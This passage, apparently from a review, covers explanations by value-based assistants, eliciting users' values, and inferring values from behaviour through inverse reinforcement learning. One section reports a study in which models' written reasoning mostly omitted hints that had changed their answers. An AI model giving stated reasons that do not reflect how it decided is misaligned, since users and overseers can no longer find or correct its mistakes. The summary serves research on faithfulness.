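Naming a foil does not always shorten the answer. If the question is "why did you get your card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, and all six factors remain under the paper's definitions. They include Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, although neither explains why the agent did not go to the shop. If the person doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which again gives all six factors.

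Contrastive answers shorten explanations more in larger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full answers with contrastive ones. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. The questions in this comparison explicitly named the alternative (the foil), so a person who asks only "why?" may not get such a short answer.

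### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff then tested whether people trusted a system more when it gave contrastive explanations. He recruited participants online and assigned each to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one pancake scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive explanation included only the last of these reasons.

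The survey received 161 responses. Winikoff removed 30 from people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 from people whose short and long ratings of trust disagreed, which left 104, about 35 in each group. The second exclusion is a possible weakness, because trust was also one of the outcomes he measured.

The median trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
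|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3 |

The last row has two readings because the paper gives the medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. Full explanations have the lowest median either way. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the study does not show that a contrastive explanation is better than none.

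Participants were also asked whether the system had done the right thing. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that it had than people who had read none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complicated. He cites a study by Frank Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the people already knew the information.

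At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The choice of foil probably explains some of this variation. When the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula", since the foil was tossing the pancake in the air. Only the full explanation included the fact that the first side was cooked, which anyone wondering why the robot had turned the pancake at that moment needed to know.

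A similar problem arises in Winikoff's supplementary material, where a drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation was that the drone had not yet reached the station and so could not charge. That explains why it was flying instead of charging, but a reader might reasonably have wanted to know why it was not guiding the rescue worker. People preferred the full explanation, which mentioned the low battery.

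The explanations in the six scenarios contain only beliefs and goals, not valuings, so the study did not test whether saying "I preferred this to that" affects trust. The two earlier surveys did test valuings, but they mainly measured which explanations people liked.

### Would the answer reveal a mistake?

An explanation can have at least three aims: to be liked, to raise trust, and to help the user notice that the system has a wrong value or wrongly links a value to an action. Achieving the first two does not guarantee the third, and a good explanation should lower the user's trust when the assistant has misunderstood them.

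The drone scenarios accidentally show how a shorter explanation could hide a fault. In two of them, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding the rescue worker. The contrastive explanations leave this out. It is probably a mistake in the wording or the tree, but participants couldn't have known that. If the drone really had the wrong task, those who trusted it less after reading the full explanation would have been right. The mistake may have contributed to the lower trust in the drone, though it can't explain the similar result for the pancake robot.

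Valuings may be particularly useful for finding mistakes. SAM's answer includes its view that speed matters most to the user. A user who walks home for the exercise can see at once that this is wrong and correct it. An answer with only beliefs, such as that there was no bicycle but enough money for the bus, would be true but would not reveal the mistake.

An explanation can reveal a wrong link only if it names the value as well as the preference. Suppose John's umbrella app has no record that rain matters. If it answers "I preferred that you leave the umbrella at home", John learns only that it disagrees with him. If it adds "because carrying it is bad for your health", he can look out of the window and see the rain that it has not taken into account. The app cannot report the missing link, because its answer can include only what somebody has recorded.

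The answer should also include the disadvantages of the chosen option. In the published care-agent example, an answer that mentioned only how much Vera likes pizza would have made the wrong meal sound reasonable. A comparison with the frozen meal on all four values would have exposed the mistake.

These arguments rest on examples, because none of the three studies measured whether people could find a fault. A direct test would give people several assistants, some with a wrong weight or link, and count how many faults they found and how often they objected to a correct choice. The nearest evidence that Winikoff cites is a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they made people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

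People may also need more than one answer. A contrastive explanation is a good start if the person can then ask about what the filter removed. In the coffee example, someone who learns that the agent preferred its own card could ask why it went to the kitchen at all, and discover that it wrongly believed Ann was out. Winikoff lists interactive explanations as future work.

### When a language model writes the reasons

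A BDI agent's explanation comes from the same tree and conditions that the agent used when it acted, so it can expose mistakes in the tree that affected the choice. A language model has no such tree. It can write "I chose the bus because you value your time", but that sentence is also generated text, and it may sound convincing even if the user's time had no effect on the choice. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

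In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful to how they reach their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

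Both models date from early 2025, and the test used exam questions instead of personal help, but it still shows why a user can't rely on a stated reason alone to find a mistake in an assistant's record of their values. Suppose an assistant books a slow, cheap train and explains that its user values thrift. If it actually chose the train because it came first in the search results, correcting the record of thrift would not change the next booking.

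A designer can check whether a value affected a choice by changing that value and leaving everything else the same. If the assistant still books the slow train after the designer removes thrift from the user's record, thrift was not necessary for the choice. The designer would have to repeat the test, because a model can give different answers to the same request. When several values favour the same option, removing one might change nothing even if the model had considered it.

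Alternatively, a program with explicit values could make the choice, and the language model would only put the program's recorded reasons into plain English. The user could then correct a weight or link and know that the correction would affect the next decision. Someone would still have to check the wording against the record. In Winikoff's study, software generated the explanations and a person put them into English, but two of the explanations still attributed the wrong task to the drone.

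## Asking people what matters to them

Before a user can correct a record of their values, someone has to create it. In the designs described so far, a designer did this by guessing how much Vera cared about sustainability or how much an umbrella benefited John's health. The obvious alternative is to ask the user. Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, built a program that interviews visually impaired people by voice so that a navigation aid can suggest routes that suit them.

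Visually impaired people's needs differ a good deal. Someone who walks with a white cane needs directions for finding a crossing, while someone with a guide dog does not. Some people cross only at traffic lights, and others never cross a street with trams. Past journeys are poor evidence of what they want, because many keep to familiar routes although they would like to travel further.

### An interview about getting around

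The program builds a tree of actions, similar to the one for Bob's routine. For each action, it asks the person which values the action promotes or demotes and where they would need help. A navigation aid could then turn the answers into rules or recommendations.

In the first of two studies, seven Czech speakers aged 32 to 69 talked to the program for up to 45 minutes. Speech recognition for Czech was unreliable, so a researcher in the room typed what they said. The program asked for a travel activity where help would be useful, then for more specific ways of doing it, the parts of each way, and the values involved. People could name anything as a value. In one sample dialogue, the user says that looking for a tram stop affects independence. The program then asks four more questions to record that link: whether the activity really affects independence, whether the effect is good or bad,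 whether "good" was the right answer, and whether the whole entry is correct.

In Berka and colleagues' study, the experimenter noted every sign of confusion and every unexpected answer. Afterwards, participants said in an interview whether they had understood the questions and whether the finished model was right. The researchers had no independent record of the participants' values to check the results against, so the study identifies kinds of mistakes but gives no figure for accuracy.

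### What people misunderstood

The word "value" caused much of the trouble. Some people reversed the relation between actions and values. An entry might list swimming as promoting "presence of a friend", when the person probably meant that a friend's company makes swimming better. Others named something bad, such as fear, as a value. The record would then show an activity that reduced fear as demoting a value, and a program that added up the links would count this against the activity.

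The tree also confused people. When asked for a more specific way of doing an activity, they often named a part of it instead. Some began with an activity so specific that the next question made no sense, and may have felt obliged to answer it anyway.

The researchers simplified the interview for the second study, which had eight Czech speakers aged 20 to 68. The program set two destinations, a doctor and a restaurant, and asked for "routes" and the parts of each route. It asked about values only for the routes, since that is where people have a choice. Users picked from seven values (comfort, health, independence, safety, socialising, time management and wealth) and rated the importance of each from 1 to 10. This version was in English and used automatic speech recognition.

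People were less confused about the tree and the concepts, and the average score on a standard usability questionnaire rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is barely acceptable. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear which change helped. Speech recognition also added errors. It transcribed "on foot" as "on food" and, three times in a row, "health" as "house", though the fixed list of values kept the second mistake out of the record.

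Berka and colleagues found that one misunderstanding leads to another. A user who loses track of the tree may misunderstand the terms and not know how to answer, and the program may then misread the answer. They therefore recommend fixing the structure and the concepts first. The program also read entries back for confirmation, which caught some errors, such as an activity called "well maybe". But some people confirmed wrong entries because they did not notice the mistake or did not want to bother correcting it, so a user's confirmation is only weak evidence that an entry is right.

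The fixed list made answering easier but limited what people could express. The researchers based it on the first study's answers and earlier research, counting "company of a friend" as socialising and "personal freedom" as independence. They left out access to information, reasoning that visually impaired travellers usually want it to save time or stay safe. A traveller who simply likes to know what is around her would have to choose another value or none.

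### Three hundred questions

Any action may affect any value, so a program that asked about every pair would need 300 questions for 30 actions and 10 values. Asking each question again for rainy days would make 600. Berka and colleagues' program avoids this by letting users name the values that matter for each route. But as with John's umbrella rules, a value that a user leaves out may be either one the route doesn't affect or one the user overlooked.

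Even a small set of situations takes many questions. Mendez (2023), in *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, used 56 questions to cover four situations, including a party where someone who wants to drink more water is tempted by sugary drinks. Fifteen people rated their agreement with statements such as that drinking water is socially acceptable. A program converted each answer into a number from −10 to 10 and showed people the results, which they could correct. More than half changed nothing. The results may have been accurate, but they largely repeated people's own answers, and after 56 questions people may have wanted to finish.

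Moonen and Tielman (2020), in *Linking actions to value categories*, tried to make each question easier by shortening the list of values that people choose from. They asked seven researchers who knew the field to pick the three of Schwartz's ten values most likely to motivate each of 40 everyday actions. A first choice earned 4 points, a second 2 and a third 1. A value was shortlisted for an action if it scored at least 9 of a possible 28 points.

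The experts agreed closely on some actions. Security scored 24 for protecting one's belongings, and conformity scored 22 for following the law. The experts agreed much less on spending time with friends, where the top scores were 9 each for hedonism and stimulation. Overall, 69 of the 400 possible pairs of action and value reached the shortlist, an average of fewer than two per action.

Moonen and Tielman then asked 135 people recruited online which value was most likely to underlie each of 19 actions. Half chose from Schwartz's full list and half from the shortlist. The shortlist group answered faster and found the task easier. Both groups reported they could give the answer they wanted for most questions, with no significant difference between them.

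That result doesn't show that the shortlists are complete, because people may not miss an option they never see. The scoring rule leaves tradition as the only value for spending time with family and drops benevolence, which scored 6. For work, it keeps achievement and self-direction but drops security, which missed the threshold by a point, so the list has no obvious choice for someone who works mainly to pay the rent.

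A person's choice from a shortlist also shows only why they do something, not its downsides for them. John might answer that he takes an umbrella for his health, but his app would still have no information that fetching it makes him late. Somebody also has to prepare a shortlist for every action. Moonen and Tielman suggest looking for groups of actions that share the same values, but leave this to future work.

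### Correcting the record during use

The record will go out of date, however thorough the first interview was. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the user and the program keep correcting it together through alignment dialogues, conversations in which they find out whether the help still fits and, if it doesn't, what to change.

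In their example, a man tells his support program that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The program asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he hasn't, but he wants more variety, and asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions less predictable. His reply corrected the program's first guess. If the program had only detected that he was skipping sessions, it might have sent encouragement to someone who was already motivated.

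Chen and colleagues distinguish three sources of mismatch. The program may reason badly, its record may have been wrong from the start, or something may have changed, such as the weather or the user's mood or goals. Some errors produce no visible mismatch. In one scenario, the program advises a man to cycle to work for his health, and he does, but for the sake of the environment. The advice looks successful, so nothing prompts the program to ask. The error might appear only later, perhaps when the program suggests driving to a gym.

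### When people want to talk

To find out what people would think of such conversations, the researchers held two online focus groups with 13 adults, whose average age was 26. The participants read dialogues for six situations, including bad weather, a low mood and a birthday party, and imagined themselves as the user.

Participants generally preferred the program to start the conversation, as long as the user could also have a say. The best moment depended on the situation and how serious the consequences would be. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) reports more of the discussion, including how much individuals differed. One participant wanted the program to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days. Another wanted it to move the session to a better day without asking. A third would uninstall a program that kept going after a clear request to stop.

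Participants liked practical suggestions, such as exercising on another day, but most disliked further questions about the reasons behind a choice. They found these questions annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood the purpose. The program could sound sarcastic or passive-aggressive when it mentioned a value. One participant said such a dialogue caused guilt, "like 'oh is health more important than your comfort?'"

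This is awkward for value-based reasoning, because the questions people disliked are the ones whose answers would help the program learn what they value. The evidence is limited, because the participants were few and mostly young, and they were reading somebody else's conversation. A question that seems intrusive on the page might feel more natural, or more intrusive, coming from a program that someone has used for months.

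### Three ways to ask why

Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, tested live conversations with 234 people recruited online. Each person told a scripted chatbot about a health goal and three situations that might get in the way. The chatbot picked one of the situations at random and asked about it in one of three ways. Some people got a series of four open questions, such as why something was important to them. Others got one open question each about the social side of the situation, its circumstances and their personal values. The rest got multiple-choice questions on the same three topics. At the end, everyone rated a recap of their reasons.

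| Way of asking | Pride in oneself (1–5) | Quality of the conversation (1–7) | Completeness of the recap (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series of "why" questions | 2.57 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Open questions on three topics | 2.89 | 4.37 | 4.17 |
| Multiple choice on three topics | 2.90 | 4.41 | 3.78 |

The "why" questions did not cause significantly more shame or guilt, though the researchers had expected them to. People who answered them did feel less proud and enjoyed the conversation less than those who answered open questions on set topics. Multiple choice produced a less complete account. Among people who had not gone beyond high school, those who answered the open questions on set topics rated the conversation lowest, perhaps because the wording was abstract.

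Each way of asking also produced some irrelevant answers. About 15% of the replies to the "why" questions explained why the person had set the goal, not why they might fail to keep to it. In the multiple-choice group, someone whose obstacle to going to the gym was illness chose "contact frequency", meaning how often they saw other people.

### How much self-knowledge an answer needs

Schwartz's work already suggests an objection to all these methods, that people may not know their values well enough to report them. When the chatbot asked directly about personal values and defined the term, only about 15% of the answers contained a value the person had not already mentioned.

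People may also answer to look good. None of these studies compared people's stated values with what they did, so the size of this problem is unknown. The focus groups suggest that it might arise when people feel judged. For example, someone who skipped a run may mention family duties rather than admit that they wanted to stay on the sofa.

People also get tired of answering questions. In the "why" series, 83% of the answers to the first question contained something new, but only 27% of the answers to the fourth did. Moonen and Tielman excluded 23 people who answered at least ten of their 19 questions within a second of seeing them. Those people were taking a paid survey, but a user who wants directions to the doctor may be just as impatient.

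Correcting a program in a concrete situation takes less self-knowledge than filling in a questionnaire, which is the best reply to the first objection. John has to think about his whole life to rate comfort against health as guiding principles, but only about the weather to say whether he wants to go running in the rain. After enough of these answers, the program could estimate how he ranks the two values without asking him to rank them. Short corrections spread over months may also be less tiring than one long interview.

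The 2025 experiment gives this reply some support. The four questions in the "why" series together produced about 27 new mentions of values per 100 people, compared with 15 from the single direct question about values. People often mentioned a value after describing something concrete, such as an obligation or who they were with, although this pattern is based on a handful of answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a program should ask about the obstacle first, then priorities and consequences, and values last.

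The program still has to work out what a correction means for other days. "Because it's raining" might reflect a concern for comfort, a fear of slipping or a wish to spare new shoes. Finding out requires the kind of follow-up question that the focus groups disliked. The program also has to determine whether to change its record or treat today as an exception, and participants found it weird when it asked whether something was a one-time event.

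Chen's 2026 thesis describes a prototype that converts a user's answers into linked facts and updates them throughout the conversation. If exercise would help, the prototype can suggest either the gym or a walk with friends, depending on the person's preferences, schedule and motives. This demonstrates that such a system is technically feasible. Neither the focus groups nor the single conversations of the 2025 experiment could show whether the record becomes more accurate over months of corrections. Until somebody tests this, a cautious design could change today's plan as soon as the user objects, but wait for several similar objections before proposing a change to the record.

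## Reading values from behaviour

An assistant could work out what someone values from what they do, rather than by asking questions, which tire people and may get incomplete answers. A phone can record where its owner walks, what she buys and which reminders she ignores, so this method takes no effort from her. But one action usually fits several sets of priorities.

Suppose Nadia walks to work instead of taking a taxi. Walking scores +3 for health and +1 for money, and the taxi scores +3 for comfort. Her assistant has two candidate sets of weights for health, money and comfort. One puts health first (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the other puts money first (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

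| Option | Total if health comes first | Total if money comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Taxi | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paid bicycle (health +3, money −2) | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Free bus (money +1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both sets of weights predict that she will walk, so seeing her walk more often would not help the assistant choose between them. Seeing her on a morning when she has to choose between the paid bicycle and the free bus would help, because with these scores she prefers the bicycle exactly when health matters more to her than money. The assistant would learn nothing from that choice about how much she cares about comfort.

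### A game about sharing money

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured this kind of ambiguity in simulated players, whose real priorities they knew. The players played the ultimatum game, in which two people divide a sum of money, here 1,000 units. The proposer demands a share and offers the rest to the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

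A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people have refused offers as high as 40% of the total. A proposer who demands 600 may therefore want money, care about fairness, or be guessing what the other player will tolerate.

Each simulated proposer has two fixed numbers. One is the difference in importance between wealth, which means getting more money, and fairness, which means an equal split. This number determines what the player would demand on values alone, from 500 to the full 1,000. The other is a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which sets how far the player follows these values instead of the norm. The norm is what other players seem to expect, and the proposer estimates it as the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders have refused and the highest they have accepted. If they refused 700 and accepted 600, the norm is 650. The actual demand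 combines the two:

demand = *w* × (demand from values) + (1 − *w*) × (demand from the norm)

The printed formula for calculating a player's demand from their values contains an error. It gives an equal split the lowest fairness score, so every player would demand all 1,000. Reversing the fairness score fixes this and gives almost the same range of useful settings as the paper reports, so the error is probably only in the printed version.

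Two players with different values can make the same demand if they also give those values different weight. Suppose the norm is 600. One player would demand 650 on values alone and mostly follows those values (*w* = 0.8). Another would demand 760 on values alone but mostly follows the norm (*w* = 0.25). Both demand 640. If the norm fell to 560, the first would demand 632 and the second 610, so a change in the norm would reveal the difference.

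### How much ambiguity remained

The researchers ran the game 100 times, with 16 proposers, 16 responders and 20 rounds in each run. A separate program tried to recover each proposer's two numbers from their demands. It tested 19,392 combinations for each player and kept those whose predicted demands came closest to the real ones. With data from four rounds or fewer, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. The share of players with a single best estimate rose with more rounds but levelled off at about 60%.

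Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the program interact with the players. In one method, the program played the responder and used its replies to push the norm into ranges it had not yet observed. In the other, it asked hypothetical questions, such as what the player would demand next if an earlier responder had refused instead of accepting. The results after ten rounds of watching were as follows.

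| Method | Players with a single best estimate | Average extra interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 57.4% | 0 |
| Watching, then playing as responder | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Watching, then asking "what if" | 83.5% | 1.8 |

The "what if" questions were far more efficient, but a real person might struggle to remember an earlier round and imagine it going differently.

These percentages may make the ambiguity after ten rounds look worse than it was, because the program counted an estimate as ambiguous even if the tied combinations were almost identical. The estimates of the difference between wealth and fairness had a standard deviation of only 0.021, on a scale nearly 2 units wide, so choosing the wrong combination would often have mattered little.

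In other ways the test was much easier than real life. The program knew the exact formula behind every demand, and the simulated players never made a mistake. The researchers had tuned these players to 5,950 human demands and replies, but by the tenth round the simulated players demanded 647 on average, compared with 584 for people. In the model, a player whose *w* is 0 follows only the norm, so no amount of watching their demands could reveal their values. The same is true of a person who always does what others expect.

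An assistant that learns from behaviour therefore needs varied situations more than it needs many observations. It could look for a choice where its remaining guesses about the person's values predict different decisions, as Nadia's assistant did with the bicycle and the bus. It could then wait for that choice to arise or ask her about it, though asking has its usual limits. It should not secretly create the choice, for example by hiding the bus from her travel options one morning, because that would be experimenting on her without her consent.

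### Learning priorities from a series of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's aims from a series of choices in which each affects the next, such as those made on a journey. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives points for each step, and trains a program to collect as many points as possible. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice, or close to it.

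Economists developed very similar mathematics to estimate consumers' preferences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16–24%. But the model has 360 million parameters, so it would be hard to use to explain to a driver which of her values a route serves.

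Even complete knowledge of a perfectly rational person's choices would not identify a single reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof. Roughly, if a program added points whenever someone arrived at a place and took them back when she left, the points for each step would change without affecting which route was best.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by naming the values in advance. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons, such as how much more comfortable one route is than another. It then estimates from a traveller's choices how much weight she gives each value.

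A person's choice depends on how much each option affects their values, as well as on the weight they give each value. In one example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A trip through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, a weighted total of −5.6. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2, a total of −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency is her top priority. An observer who assumed that people always follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that she puts sustainability first.

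The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters balanced good professional practice against saving lives at any risk to themselves, and the program recovered the weight they gave each value almost exactly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. Results were mixed in the second simulation, which used part of Shanghai's road network and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

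| Driver's real weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 |

The program still reproduced the drivers' best routes perfectly. It got some weights wrong because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights lead to the same routes, as with Nadia's walk.

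The errors would matter only if the assistant did more than give directions on those roads, or if conditions changed. The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability, but the assistant would give it a weight of about 0.15. It might falsely cite her concern for the environment when explaining a route, or use the same weight when choosing her groceries. Its directions could also go wrong if she bought an electric car, because energy use would no longer follow travel time in the same way.

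The results depend on the assumptions that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everybody agrees on what each one means in practice. They also depend on the assumptions that the effects of the steps can be added together and that each person combines the values using fixed, non-negative weights. People are assumed to choose whatever best serves those values, with other motives only breaking ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real societies and people may not fit this description.

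The program also had far more information than an assistant would. It learned the meaning of each value from 10,000 scored comparisons in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the road simulation. It learned the weights from each simulated person's complete decision rule instead of a sample of their trips. No people took part, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the results apply to real data.

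### Separating wants from mistakes

These methods assume that people choose what serves their values, or that the observer knows how their choices depart from those values. But Nadia may take the bus because money matters more to her than health, or because she misread the price of the bicycle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between such explanations.

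A person can be modelled as a pair: a reward function, *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's errors and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. Tom, for example, smokes every day, and at least four such pairs fit everything he does.

| What Tom wants | How he pursues it |
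|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| The opposite of what he does | He always picks the worst option for his aims |
| Good health, among other things | Fairly well, but cravings often get in the way |

Most people would choose the last explanation. Watching Tom for longer wouldn't help a program reach the same conclusion, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

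When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce Tom's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three need little more than that description. The first, for example, only adds a rule that whatever Tom does is what he wants. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the absurd explanations.

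Simplicity also fails to distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which Tom's wants are all reversed and so is the way he acts on them. Reversing both leaves his behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. An assistant that accepted the mirror image would treat damaging Tom's health as helping him.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, and that the mirror image is about as short as the original, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, on the less formal evidence that people's biases vary in detailed ways and that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person. The mirror image is a serious problem even if this conjecture is wrong.

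They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. A program cannot learn these assumptions from observation, but people use them all the time to understand each other. This is why most people would agree about Tom.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

One reply is that the necessary assumptions are easy to make. Nobody seriously thinks that Tom always does the opposite of what he wants. A designer could assume that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. Many programs are already built on this assumption, and it works well for occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button.

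Reading values from behaviour works badly when a person's errors always go in the same direction. Suppose Tom smokes, and each cigarette scores +2 for pleasure now and −5 for health later. If the assistant assumes that he gives later harm its full weight, it will conclude that pleasure matters to him more than 2.5 times as much as health. But if a craving makes him count only 30% of the later harm, the −5 counts as only −1.5, and he would smoke even if health mattered a little more to him than pleasure. The assistant could therefore draw opposite conclusions about his priorities from the same behaviour, depending on how much weight it assumes he gives to later harm.

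*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test the effect of wrong assumptions about irrational behaviour. Treating every kind of irrational behaviour as random error damaged the estimates far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted character heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further away. A program that assumes only random error infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

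An observer can also be wrong about which options a person noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks an expensive packet of peanuts, and a robot that wrongly assumes she also saw a cheaper packet with more in it. In the worst case, such a mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. Sometimes the observer cannot find any aims that explain the behaviour, which is at least a warning that its assumptions are wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour a program could not reproduce just by adjusting the aims it attributed to the driver.

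The best support for modest assumptions comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They asked how accurate a model of human error has to be. They proved that a tiny inaccuracy can cause an enormous error in the inferred aims, but their proof relies on an artificial case constructed to produce that error. More encouragingly, they also proved that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred aims is at most a fixed multiple of the model's inaccuracy, so a more accurate model gives a tighter guarantee.

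Tom's case illustrates the second result. If he counts 30% of later harm, his smoking is consistent with health mattering up to 1.33 times as much as pleasure. An assistant that assumed 35% would put the limit at 1.14, which is much closer than the 0.4 it would get by assuming he counts all of the harm.

Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more realistic, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved. This is encouraging, but the aim was a single number, and the researchers knew the correct answer. They also assumed throughout that a correct model of the person would identify a unique aim, which is often false for values.

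The two arguments are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that an approximately correct model of human error can be good enough. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a designer cannot determine from behaviour alone whether the model is approximately correct, so its assumptions need support from other evidence.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes getting that evidence from tasks where the aim is already known. An assistant could, for example, ask Tom to find the cheapest train to Leeds and observe his mistakes. This might show that he stops searching too early or overlooks the small print, but not how he behaves during a craving, which the assistant needs to know to interpret his smoking.

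### How closely behaviour follows stated values

Psychologists also have evidence about the link between values and behaviour from asking people about both. The value-action gap is the difference between the values people state and the choices they make, and its size varies from value to value. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared Schwartz's ten values with common behaviours that express them.

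| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Social norms may explain part of this pattern. Most people help their friends and obey the rules at work because others expect it, whether or not they place a high value on benevolence and conformity. Like a player in the ultimatum game who follows only the norm, they reveal little about their own priorities. People face less social pressure to skydive, so someone who does it probably values stimulation.

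In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people how often they performed 209 acts and looked for those characteristic of each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. In a second study, people reported what they were doing in real time, which relies less on memory. Both studies still depended on people's own accounts of their behaviour.

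Lee, Bardi and colleagues note in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that studies usually find weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. They propose that the relation is stronger for values a person considers important. If so, an assistant could learn more from someone's behaviour about their most important values than about how they rank the others.

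Even when a behaviour correlates moderately with a value, it is weak evidence of what one person values. Suppose the importance of a value and the frequency of a matching behaviour correlate at 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, someone who shows the behaviour more than most people has about a 63% chance of also holding the value more strongly than most, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

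*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared people's stated values with their choices in realistic situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend without consulting her. People chose between four responses written to express different values, such as insisting on being consulted or focusing on how much the boy would enjoy the day. The researchers recruited 55 people in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Each completed a standard questionnaire about values and then responded to more than 100 situations.

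The correlation between the values people stated and those their choices expressed was 0.41, and the study found a similar gap in language models. The figure for people compares the group's average questionnaire score for each of ten values with the group's average choices, so it cannot show how far any individual departed from their stated values. With only ten pairs of numbers, a correlation of this size could also easily arise by chance.

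Inconsistency may also explain some of the mismatch. When the researchers repeated a few situations later in the survey, people gave the same response only 69% of the time. The choices were hypothetical, so the study could not show what people would actually do. Its clearest lesson for a personal assistant is how much people differ. The correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so an assistant could not safely use the average person's priorities as a guide to its user's.

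### When habits oppose values

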